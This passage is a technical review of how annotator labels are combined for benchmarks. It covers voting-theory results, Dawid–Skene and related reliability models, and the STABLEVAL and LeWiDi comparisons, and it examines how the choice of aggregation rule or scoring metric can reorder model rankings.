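Kruger, Endriss and colleagues (2014), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, extended May's result to any number of labels. They proved that plurality is the only rule that always returns a result for an item with votes, looks at each item separately, treats annotators and labels symmetrically, and is positively responsive. They also showed that any rule that always returns a label chosen by at least one annotator can be written as a weighted plurality vote. Such rules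 include dictatorships and many other unattractive rules, so calling a benchmark's labels a "weighted vote" reveals little unless its makers publish the weights.

They also show that, with two labels, the difference rule gives exactly the same labels as majority vote if every annotator labels every item. So in the two-label case, switching from one rule to the other can reorder models only when annotators have labelled different sets of items, as they usually have in crowdsourcing.

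Kruger and colleagues then had crowd workers sort 300 questions from telephone conversations into four types, with ten votes per question. Plurality matched the expert labels on 85.7% of the questions, and four bias-correcting rules matched 86.7% to 87.7%. The best rule weighted each vote by the inverse of how often that worker used the label. It found 73% of the rhetorical questions, which workers tended to miss, while plurality found 42%. However, the experts agreed with only 72% of its "rhetorical" labels, compared with 90% of plurality's. Switching from plurality to this rule could add many points to the score of a model that often answers "rhetorical", even though overall agreement with the experts rose by only two percentage points, or six questions. Plurality also had seven ties that the researchers counted as errors, so a good tie-breaking rule might have closed that six-question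 gap.

Qing, Endriss and colleagues, in *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, compared aggregation rules on three datasets and found that a different rule performed best on each. They added a rule that estimates each annotator's accuracy *a* from how often they agree with the plurality label, then weights their votes by log((k − 1)a/(1 − a)), where k is the number of labels. With two labels, this is Nitzan and Paroush's formula. With four labels, an annotator who is right 40% of the time still gets a positive weight, because random guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

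| Dataset | Plurality | Best rule | Best rule's agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 text pairs | 85.6% | Weights from agreement with plurality | 93.3% |
| 150 uses of "among" | 81.3% | Relative | 84.0% |
| 300 questions | 85.7% | Inverse frequency | 87.7% |

The large gain in the first row comes partly from the scoring, since Qing and colleagues counted all 65 ties against plurality. The gain over majority vote with random tie-breaking is under four points. One lexicographer supplied the expert labels for the second dataset. The researchers suspect that this person overused one of the three senses of "among", so the relative rule may have won partly because it matched one person's habits.

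Accuracy also depended on the number of annotators, rising most between three and five votes per item. The agreement-based rule needed only six or seven votes to do about as well as plurality did with ten.

### Three or more labels

With three or more labels, sensible voting rules can disagree about the winner. Suppose seven annotators rank "hate", "offensive" and "neither" for one comment:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
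|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hate | Offensive | Neither |
| 2 | Offensive | Neither | Hate |
| 2 | Neither | Offensive | Hate |

Plurality counts first choices, so "hate" wins with three. A Condorcet rule picks the label that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. Here that label is "offensive", which beats "hate" four to three and "neither" five to two. The Borda rule gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, and "offensive" wins again with nine points, while the other two labels get six each.

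Borda and Condorcet can also disagree. Suppose three of five annotators rank the labels hate > offensive > neither, and the other two rank them offensive > neither > hate. "Hate" wins every head-to-head vote by three to two, but "offensive" wins the Borda count by seven points to six because nobody ranks it last.

Borda and Condorcet rules cannot be used on most datasets because each annotator gave only one label. In the first example, such a dataset would contain three votes for "hate" and two for each of the other labels, but not the second choices that made "offensive" win. Endriss and Fernández conclude that when each annotator gives one label and the rule ignores votes on other items, plurality is the only reasonable choice, apart from details such as ties and minimum margins.

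Labels that form a scale are an exception. If "offensive" lies between "neither" and "hate", and annotators prefer labels closer to their own choice, the middle vote is the Condorcet winner. The fourth of the seven votes, sorted from mildest to harshest, is "offensive", so a benchmark maker could identify it as the winner from single labels. This depends on an assumption about annotators' second choices that cannot be checked from the dataset.

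### Combining labels before or after ranking

Majority labels can also produce a model ranking that most annotators would reject. Suppose three annotators label five items that decide the ranking of models A and B. Each cell shows which model the annotator's label supports.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | A | A | B | B | A, 3–2 |
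| Annotator 2 | B | B | A | A | A | A, 3–2 |
| Annotator 3 | B | B | B | B | B | B, 5–0 |
| Majority label | B | B | A | B | B | B, 4–1 |

Two of the three annotators rank A first, yet B wins four items to one under majority labels. Voting theorists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. In its usual form, most voters prefer one of two parties overall, but a majority sides with the other party on most issues.

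The conflict arises because a ranking omits how strongly each annotator favours a model. Annotators 1 and 2 narrowly prefer A, while annotator 3 prefers B on every item. Averaging each model's accuracy across the three annotators includes those margins and puts B ahead, with nine of the 15 votes. But averaging can also disagree with majority labels. If A had all three votes on each of two items and B had two of the three votes on each of the other three items, B would win on majority labels by three items to two, but A would win on average accuracy with nine of the 15 votes.

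Combining labels first makes sense if each item has a true label to recover. If annotators represent users with different standards, a benchmark maker might care more about how many users each model suits, which means ranking the models by each annotator's labels and then combining the rankings. But this requires enough labels from each annotator. In the text-pair dataset, most workers labelled 20 pairs, and two similar models might disagree on only one or two of them.

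### Where Arrow's theorem applies

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with more than two options, no method of combining several people's rankings into one can meet all of five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes these conditions in detail. The method must accept any set of individual rankings, and it must always return a ranking, possibly with ties. If everyone ranks A above B, the result must too. The method must not let one person's preferences always prevail. Finally, the order of A and B in the result must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

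The theorem applies if a benchmark maker ranks three or more models separately for each annotator and then combines the rankings. Suppose three annotators produce the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so pairwise majority vote produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count avoids such cycles, but adding or removing model C can change the order of A and B.

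Arrow's theorem does not apply when annotators cast one vote per item, because they name a label instead of ranking the options. It also does not cover choices between only two labels. Scoring models against the finished reference labels is outside the theorem too, because accuracy gives each model a number. Ranking models by accuracy cannot produce a cycle, and adding a third model leaves the first two scores unchanged. A rank reversal caused by a new aggregation rule is therefore a different problem from the one Arrow identified. The theorem also does not apply to averaging accuracy across annotators, because averaging uses the size of the scores and Arrow allowed only their order.

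Researchers have mostly applied Arrow's ideas to combining scores from different tasks or metrics, treating each task or metric as a voter. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) re-ranked systems on two sets of language tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE, using voting rules instead of average scores. All five rules it compared kept the same system first on GLUE, but three changed first place on SuperGLUE. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places on GLUE. The paper's Kendall's tau figures are less dependable, because it reports a tau of 0.24 between the Borda and average-score rankings of 22 SuperGLUE systems, but also that the two rankings have the same top five and the same bottom seven, which would force tau to be at least 0.34.

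Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to argue that benchmarks face a trade-off between diversity and stability: the more model rankings differ across tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes can alter the combined ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for conditions under which the problem disappears. On a benchmark covering 57 exam subjects, they found that in 51 subjects, some set of three accuracy and efficiency metrics produced a cycle under pairwise majority vote. When they averaged ranks instead, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. But majority vote works if the models can be arranged along one line, the same for all metrics, so that each metric has a top point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. This held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations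 of models and metrics they tested, or about 41%.

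## Dawid–Skene and other rules that weight annotators by reliability

Giving more weight to accurate annotators improves the labels, but a benchmark maker rarely knows who is accurate. Dawid–Skene estimates each annotator's accuracy from the votes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the method in medicine, to combine records of the same patient when nobody knew the true answers. It uses provisional answers to estimate each observer's error rates, then uses those rates to improve the answers.

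### The model

Dawid–Skene assumes that each item has one true label. It describes the votes with two sets of unknown numbers:

- Class shares: π(k) is the share of items whose true label is k.
- One confusion matrix per annotator: θⱼ(k, l) is the chance that annotator j gives label l to an item whose true label is k.

Dawid–Skene also assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. For a truly offensive comment, this means that one annotator's mistake doesn't change the probability that another annotator makes one.

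A confusion matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure. If an annotator flags 95% of offensive comments but also 30% of harmless ones, their "offensive" vote only about triples the odds that a comment is offensive (0.95/0.30), while their "not offensive" vote divides those odds by 14 (0.70/0.05).

Bayes' rule combines the votes on an item, where yⱼ is annotator j's vote:

P(true label is k) ∝ π(k) × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yⱼ)

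Suppose two labels are equally common and three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, regardless of the true label. The first labels a comment offensive, and the other two label it not offensive.

- Offensive: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072
- Not offensive: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

Dividing each figure by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.8 for "offensive" and 0.2 for "not offensive". Majority vote would have chosen "not offensive", so a model that answered "offensive" gains a point if the benchmark maker switches to Dawid–Skene with hard labels.

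Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, show how the Dawid–Skene model handles annotators who ignore the items. If someone votes "offensive" 90% of the time whatever the comment contains, an "offensive" vote from them multiplies the probability of each label by 0.9 and cancels out.

### Estimating error rates without true labels

The usual way to fit the model is expectation–maximisation (EM), which repeats two steps. Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024), in *Peerannot*, a software library for combining crowd labels, describe the procedure:

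1. Start with the majority label for each item.
2. Maximisation: estimate the class shares and confusion matrices from the current labels.
3. Expectation: use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

If qᵢ(k) is the current probability that item i has true label k, and N is the number of items, the maximisation step is

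π(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(k)

θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of qᵢ(k) over items that j labelled l) / (sum of qᵢ(k) over all items that j labelled)

Many versions add a small number to each count. Otherwise, an annotator who had made no mistakes so far would get an error rate of zero, and their vote could rule out a label no matter how everyone else voted.

The votes can reveal accuracy because accurate annotators agree with others more often. With two equally common labels, and annotators who are equally accurate on both, the agreement rate a between annotators with accuracies p and r satisfies

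2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2r − 1)

In the example above, the 90% annotator agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. These three agreement rates are enough to work out all three accuracies.

The same agreement rates also fit accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40%, because swapping the two labels throughout leaves every rate unchanged. Starting EM from majority labels steers it towards the solution in which most annotators are better than chance. If most are worse than chance, EM will probably get the labels backwards.

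### MACE and GLAD

With K possible labels, Dawid–Skene estimates K(K − 1) error rates per annotator, which is two for two labels and 20 for five. Two well-known alternatives estimate fewer parameters per annotator.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model, MACE, in which an annotator either tries or "spams" on each item. An annotator who tries always gives the true label, while one who spams picks a label without regard to the item, for instance by always clicking the first option. MACE estimates how often each annotator tries and how often they pick each label when spamming, which takes five numbers per annotator when there are five labels. If there are two labels and spamming annotators pick each equally often, someone who tries on 80% of items is right 90% of the time.

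In MACE, a wrong label never depends on the true one, so the model cannot represent annotators who sincerely confuse particular labels. For example, it does not fit an annotator who reads hateful comments as merely offensive but labels everything else correctly.

GLAD adds the difficulty of the item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, give each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β, with

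P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

An annotator with an ability of 2.2 is right 90% of the time when β is 1, 75% when β is 0.5, and close to 50% on the hardest items. GLAD uses only one number per annotator and one per item. It has no separate error rates for different labels, so it cannot represent an annotator who flags too many items.

In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, Whitehill and colleagues found that GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. They give the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but it was probably the reverse, because majority vote would have made almost no errors with so many good labellers. On 160 photographs of real and posed smiles, GLAD matched expert labels on 78% and majority vote on 72%, a difference of ten photographs.

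### Where the weights go wrong

Dawid–Skene needs many labels from each annotator. The 58% and 52% agreement rates above are six points apart, and with 100 shared items each has a standard error of about five points. In about 38% of such samples, the two weaker annotators would agree on half the items or fewer, which would suggest that at least one of them was guessing.

Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, warn that the confusion matrix becomes harder to fill as the number of label options grows. Lefort and colleagues give an example from LabelMe, a set of photographs in eight classes with at most three labels per photograph. An image classifier trained on Dawid–Skene labels scored 81.1% on the test set, compared with 85.6% for majority labels and 87.5% for GLAD labels.

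Benchmark makers can supply some of the missing information. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, uses Dawid–Skene to produce its reference labels. Its makers fixed the labels of a trusted subset that five people had annotated, and used it to set the crowd workers' starting error rates. For their in-house experts, they added the equivalent of 50 correct answers to the starting counts, so the model gave the experts' labels high weight from the first round. These choices probably make the reference labels more accurate, but they also mean that the makers decided part of the weighting themselves.

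Correlated errors are more damaging, because Dawid–Skene treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If one of the two 60% annotators copies the other, they agree on every item, and each agrees with the 90% annotator 58% of the time. The model fits these votes perfectly by treating the two matching annotators as always right and the best annotator as right 58% of the time. The resulting labels are 60% accurate, whereas the best annotator's labels alone are 90% accurate.

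Language models that label data have overlapping training data, similar architectures and often the same prompts, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of such models and found that Dawid–Skene was less accurate than majority vote on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another (70.7% against 72.0%). It was more accurate on AlphaNLI, which asks for the likelier explanation of an event (89.5% against 88.7%). The methods were within 0.1 points of each other on two other datasets.

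A group of annotators who consistently read items differently from the rest also violates the assumptions. Suppose three annotators share one standard for insults and two share another. The standards conflict on a fifth of comments, and everyone follows their own group's standard 95% of the time. Members of the smaller group are then right only 77% of the time by the larger group's standard. Those accuracies give each of their votes a weight of 1.2, compared with 2.9 for each vote from the larger group.

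If one member of the larger group accidentally votes with the smaller group on a disputed comment, majority vote picks the smaller group's label by three votes to two, while Dawid–Skene picks the larger group's label by 5.9 to 5.4. A model that shares the smaller group's standard would therefore lose points if the benchmark switched to Dawid–Skene, even though nobody in that group was careless.

Braylan and colleagues call the method's reliance on agreement "a popularity contest for labels" and advise against combining labels when a task is subjective or annotators share a bias. *NUTMEG* (2025) found the same weakness in simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators. As the smaller group disagreed more often, earlier models became worse at recovering its labels but remained accurate for the larger group. NUTMEG instead estimates a separate label for each group.

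Dawid–Skene is also a poor fit for continuous ratings, because it sorts items into a fixed number of classes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when the underlying quality is continuous, the method may be no more accurate than a plain average, no matter how many items people rate.

### How well the rules recover true labels

Researchers can test an aggregation rule by checking whether its labels match the truth, whether its ranking of models survives a change of annotators, or whether it ranks models in the same order as another rule. Success on one test does not guarantee success on the others. For example, a rule that ranked models alphabetically would give the same ranking with any set of annotators, regardless of how accurate the labels were. A rule might also correct hundreds of labels without changing the ranking.

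Most work on Dawid–Skene has tested how well it recovers the true labels. The standard comparison from before language models took over much of the labelling is *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), in which Paun, Carpenter and colleagues fitted six annotation models to four datasets. The table shows how often majority vote and two of the six models matched expert labels.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE |
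|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 177 | 34 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Text pairs | 800 | 164 | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Order of events | 462 | 76 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Phrase Detectives | 5,892 | 294 | 88% | 94% | 93% |

Endriss and Fernández used the same text pairs. In their tests, majority vote reached 91.9% when ties went to "no", about as good as Dawid–Skene. A better tie-breaking rule could therefore have provided most of the gain on this dataset.

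The larger gain was on data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide what a phrase refers to. A few skilled players supplied most of the labels, and many others were much less accurate. Self-confessed spammers nearly always chose the most common label, and Dawid–Skene can detect this pattern and give their labels little or no weight.

Paun and colleagues also tested how well each model predicted held-out votes. Dawid–Skene did worse on the word meanings and text pairs than a version that pulls each annotator's error rates towards the group average, which suggests that Dawid–Skene had fitted noise. That version did worse on Phrase Detectives, where it matched only 89% of expert labels, probably because the skilled players differed so much from the rest.

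Simulations tend to favour Dawid–Skene more strongly. Lefort and colleagues simulated 30 workers who followed its assumptions, and it recovered 89% of the labels, against 77.5% for majority vote. In another test, of what they call correlated mistakes, groups of workers had the same confusion matrix. Dawid–Skene recovered 75.5% of the labels, compared with 71% for majority vote and 64.5% for GLAD. But those workers answered independently, so the test did not cover the copying problem described above.

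*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulated annotators who check product categories. Dawid–Skene recovered clearly more labels than majority vote, while a simpler running score of each annotator's reliability barely helped.

### STABLEVAL: the same systems under three rules

None of these studies ranked AI systems under different rules. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, did so on four datasets in which people judged the systems' own outputs or conversations. They converted the judgements to two or three levels, such as incorrect, partly correct and correct, and compared three ways of combining them:

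- Majority vote.
- Hard Dawid–Skene, which gives each response its most likely level.
- Posterior expected credit, which keeps Dawid–Skene's probabilities and awards the average credit.

Suppose the Dawid–Skene model gives a response a 20% chance of being incorrect, 30% of being partly correct and 50% of being correct. If those levels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, the response earns 1 under hard Dawid–Skene, which uses the most probable level, and 0.65 under expected credit. A system's score is its average credit. The two methods use the same model of annotators and differ only in how they convert its probabilities into credit, although Bonagiri and colleagues present expected credit as an alternative to Dawid–Skene.

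| Dataset | What people judged | Systems | Responses | Annotators | Systems that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | 6 | 960 | 65 | 0 |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse in chatbot conversations | 2 | 2,894 | 8 | 0 |
| QAGS | Accuracy of news summaries | 2 | 953 | 169 | 0 |
| MSLR | Summaries of medical research | 6 | 39 | 2 | 5 (as reported) |

The last column compares majority vote with expected credit. On the first three datasets, hard Dawid–Skene gave the same order too.

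The unchanged rankings are weaker evidence than they look. ConvAbuse and QAGS each have only one pair of systems to compare, and the gap was at least 0.125 under every rule. On MT-Bench, expected credit raised Vicuna-13b's score by 0.144, more than any other system's, but Vicuna had started 0.266 behind the next chatbot. The only close pair was GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, with GPT-4 ahead by 0.010 under majority vote, 0.022 under hard Dawid–Skene and 0.007 under expected credit. With 160 answers each, a lead of 0.007 is about one answer.

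The top two did swap places when Bonagiri and colleagues changed how they counted ties. MT-Bench's annotators (experts and the benchmark's authors) had compared pairs of answers, and the main analysis counted a win as correct, a tie as partly correct and a loss as incorrect. When ties counted as wins, GPT-3.5-turbo led by 0.939 to 0.930. Bonagiri and colleagues reasonably regard the two models as statistically indistinguishable.

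The conversion also makes annotators seem to disagree more than they do. An answer can get a "correct" from an annotator who compared it with a weak answer and an "incorrect" from one who compared it with a strong answer, even if the two would have agreed on both comparisons. Dawid–Skene then treats the difference as annotator error.

### What moved on MSLR

On MSLR, the scores and ranks were as follows:

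| System | Responses | Majority vote | Hard Dawid–Skene | Expected credit | Rank, majority vote | Rank, expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPNXTA | 6 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 1 | 2 |
| VNCH8M | 5 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.848 | 2 | 1 |
| PX7SGV | 8 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.691 | 3 | 3 |
| AQ85CE | 4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 4 | 5 |
| JB6Z8F | 8 | 0.562 | 0.688 | 0.653 | 5= | 4 |
| 8FWF5T | 8 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.547 | 5= | 6 |

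The reported figure of five moves holds if JB6Z8F and 8FWF5T, which tied at the bottom, share fifth place. If JB6Z8F is ranked fifth and 8FWF5T sixth, only four systems moved. In either case, only two of the 15 pairs reversed: VNCH8M overtook SPNXTA, and JB6Z8F overtook AQ85CE. Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties, is 0.69. Hard Dawid–Skene reversed the same two pairs, so keeping the probabilities did not change which systems traded places.

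First place changed, but the result depends on very few responses. VNCH8M trailed by 0.05 under majority vote, and raising one of its five responses by one level would have added 0.1 to its score.

Majority vote also left 12 of the 39 responses tied, because the dataset had only two annotators and they disagreed on those responses. *STABLEVAL* does not state how it broke ties. No system scored lower under hard Dawid–Skene than under majority vote, as expected if majority vote had given tied responses the lower level. Much of the reordering could therefore come from the tie-breaking rule.

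Two annotators are also too few for Dawid–Skene. With three levels, their paired votes provide eight independent frequencies, but the model has 14 free parameters (two class shares, plus six error rates for each annotator). Many combinations of error rates fit the votes equally well, so the result depends partly on the starting values and the smoothing.

### Stability when the annotators change

Bonagiri and colleagues define ranking stability as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from all annotators and the rankings from random subsets of them. For the real datasets, they report the standard deviation of each system's rank across subsets, averaged over systems. A lower value means a more stable ranking.

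| Dataset | Majority vote | Hard Dawid–Skene | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Expected credit was the most stable method on MT-Bench and the least stable on MSLR. Its advantage on MT-Bench was modest. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures and mentions only 10 repetitions per configuration, so the difference between 0.223 and 0.197 in particular could be chance.

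Bonagiri and colleagues also argue mathematically that majority vote is unstable whenever a single vote decides the label of at least one item. This claim is too strong, because one changed label cannot reorder systems whose scores are far apart. ConvAbuse has only about three ratings per response, so a single vote probably decided the label for many of the 22% of responses on which annotators disagreed, yet its ranking never changed.

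### STABLEVAL's synthetic tests

The synthetic tests used artificial ratings of six systems whose true quality was known. Hard Dawid–Skene estimated the systems' scores with the smallest error in all 24 settings. The paper's text describes expected credit as consistently better than majority vote, but its table shows a larger error for expected credit than for majority vote in six settings. With three ratings per response, the mean squared error was 0.0057 for expected credit, 0.0048 for majority vote and 0.0036 for hard Dawid–Skene.

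This is likely because the model uses the same class shares for every system, which pulls the scores of good and bad systems towards the average. Suppose one system truly passes 90% of the time and another 10%, and annotators are 80% accurate. With three annotators, the better system would score about 0.76 under expected credit and 0.82 under majority vote. With five annotators, the scores would be 0.82 and 0.85, respectively.

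The same effect undermines the paper's argument that scores from a full and a reduced panel converge as the number of responses grows. Fewer ratings per response mean a stronger pull towards the average, and collecting more responses does not remove it. The systems can still rank in the same order, because the pull affects all of them.

The rankings were far more robust than the scores. When 40% of the artificial annotators were adversarial, majority vote's error was more than twice Dawid–Skene's, but it still ordered 98.8% of system pairs correctly, compared with 99.7% for hard Dawid–Skene and 99.8% for expected credit. With three ratings per response, hard Dawid–Skene cut majority vote's error by a quarter, but both ordered 99.2% of pairs correctly. Hard Dawid–Skene and expected credit had identical stability scores at every number of ratings tested, which is hard to reconcile with the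 claim that expected credit is more stable.

All three rules made the most ranking mistakes when the systems were close in quality. In that setting, majority vote ordered 96.9% of pairs correctly, and the other two rules each ordered 97.6% correctly. For six systems, that is roughly one misordered pair in every two rankings under majority vote, and a little over one in every three under the other rules.

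## Scoring models against soft labels

Benchmark makers who keep the split of votes as a soft label must choose how to score models against it. Several scores are in use, and they can rank the same models differently on the same soft labels.

### Expected agreement

The simplest score is the chance that a model's answer matches the label given by a randomly chosen annotator of that item. It suits models that give a single answer. If three of five annotators called a comment offensive, a model that answers "offensive" scores 0.6 and one that answers "not offensive" scores 0.4. The average over all items is the model's expected agreement.

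With two labels, this amounts to majority-vote accuracy with unequal weights. Let p be the majority's share of the votes on an item. Two models that give the same answer earn the same credit. On a deciding item, one model gives the majority's label and earns p, while the other earns 1 − p, so the gap between them is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is the vote margin. Majority accuracy gives every deciding item a gap of 1.

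| Vote | Majority's share | Weight under majority accuracy | Weight under expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |

One unanimous deciding item therefore counts as much as five that split three to two. An evenly split item has no weight, so the tie-breaking rule no longer has any effect.

These weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has five unanimous items and five on which annotators split three to two. Model A matches the majority on three of the unanimous items and all five split ones. Model B matches it on all five unanimous items and two of the split ones.

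| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Credit on unanimous items | 3 × 1 = 3.0 | 5 × 1 = 5.0 |
| Credit on split items | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Expected agreement (total) | 6.0 | 7.4 |

The models differ on five items. A wins three, each worth 0.2, and B wins two, each worth 1, so A's lead of one item becomes a deficit of 1.4. In general, B overtakes A if the margins on the fewer items B wins add up to more than the margins on the items A wins.

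The reweighting can be substantial on real data. In the tweet dataset that Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues released in 2021, annotators split three to two on about 28% of the tweets and were unanimous on 42%. If two models disagreed equally often on every kind of tweet, the three-to-two tweets would carry only about 9% of the total weight and the unanimous ones 64%. Models probably disagree more often on the divided tweets, which would raise their share somewhat.

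Under expected agreement, the best answer to any one item is still the majority's label, so a model that always gave that label would come first under both scores. In the example above, it could earn at most 8 points out of 10, because the annotators disagree. With three or more labels, the gap between models A and B on an item is the share of annotators who chose A's answer minus the share who chose B's, so expected agreement can give different scores to two models that both missed the most popular label.

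In 2021, *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, by Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, introduced a similar score. It compares each prediction with the opinions of individual annotators, after estimating how consistent each annotator is and filtering out the inconsistency. On a task of detecting toxic comments, this lowered the measured ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73, where 1 means that every toxic comment ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. The drop suggests that conventional scores can greatly overstate how often people would agree with a classifier. However, a lower score for one classifier does not show whether the method would change the ranking of two classifiers.

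### Scores for models that output probabilities

Many models can give a probability for each label, and a benchmark maker can compare those probabilities with the shares of the vote. The commonest score is cross-entropy. If a share pₖ of the annotators chose label k and the model gave it probability qₖ, then

cross-entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives each of two labels 50% scores 0.693 on every item, whatever the annotators chose.

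Cross-entropy stays above zero on a divided item even when the model's probabilities qₖ match the vote shares pₖ exactly. *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero for an exact match. It equals cross-entropy minus the entropy of the annotators' votes. That entropy is the same for every model, so the two scores always rank models identically on the same items. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version that averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the model's probabilities and the vote shares from their midpoint.

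The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences, Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|. The table compares three of these scores on an item where four of five annotators chose the same label.

| Model's probability for the majority label | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.051 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.024 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.058 | 0.38 |
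| 1.00 | Infinite | 0.075 | 0.40 |

All three measures give the accurate forecast of 0.80 the best score, but they don't all rank the others the same way. A model that answers 0.60 beats one that answers 0.99 on cross-entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence, but narrowly loses on Manhattan distance. Cross-entropy is the only measure without an upper limit. Scoring software usually replaces a probability of zero with a tiny positive number, so the cross-entropy penalty for a confident miss depends partly on the number the programmer chose.

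Manhattan distance can reward overconfidence when few people label each item. Suppose 80% of all potential annotators would call a comment offensive, and three of them label it. All three will say "offensive" 51% of the time. A model that forecasts 0.8 will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.41 from the votes, while one that forecasts 1.0 will average 0.40. The overconfident model scores slightly better, even though the other matches the population exactly. Cross-entropy would favour the forecast of 0.8.

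The soft label also depends on a rule. Wright and Augenstein compare four ways to produce one from the votes. The first uses the plain vote shares. The second uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each vote count before taking shares. The other two use the probabilities from Dawid–Skene and MACE. A three-to-two vote is 60–40 under the first method and 73–27 under the second, so the item's weight in expected agreement would rise from 0.2 to 0.46. Wright and Augenstein used the labels for training, and no method was best on all four of their tasks. A leaderboard that says it uses "soft labels" could therefore be scoring models against any of several references.

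### LeWiDi 2023: two rankings of the same submissions

*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a competition in which 30 teams predicted how annotators had voted. The organisers ranked the teams by cross-entropy against the vote shares and also published F1 scores against majority labels, with ties broken at random. They call the two overall rankings "not very dissimilar".

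The competition used four datasets. HS-Brexit contains 1,120 English tweets about Brexit and immigration, which six people checked for hate speech. ArMIS has 943 Arabic tweets, each labelled for sexism by a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. The other two are ConvAbuse, the collection of chatbot conversations that also appeared in *STABLEVAL*, and MD-Agreement, the 2021 tweet dataset.

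The tau values below are calculated from the published tables, not reported by the organisers. They leave out the organisers' baseline and adjust for ties.

| Dataset | Systems | Pairs in opposite orders | Kendall's tau | First by cross-entropy | First by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | 25 | 46 of 300 | 0.69 | PALI | chencheng498 |
| ArMIS | 23 | 58 of 253 | 0.53 | PALI and Colain | Sana and Lon-eå |
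| ConvAbuse | 23 | 53 of 253 | 0.57 | Duxy | PALI |
| MD-Agreement | 25 | 57 of 300 | 0.60 | Duxy, chencheng498 and king001 | PALI |

Each team could submit up to five sets of predictions per dataset. The tables list the F1 score of the submission with the team's best cross-entropy, which helps the comparison because both scores come from the same submission. Some teams had a better F1 with a different submission. On MD-Agreement, for example, two teams had a listed F1 of 62.5 but reached 77.9 with another submission.

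First place changed on all four datasets, though the margins were often very small. PALI's F1 lead was 0.03 points on ConvAbuse and 0.1 points on MD-Agreement. The same seven teams filled the top seven places in both overall rankings, in different orders, so "not very dissimilar" fairly describes which teams were strong. It describes the rankings on individual datasets less well, since between 15% and 23% of pairs of teams changed order.

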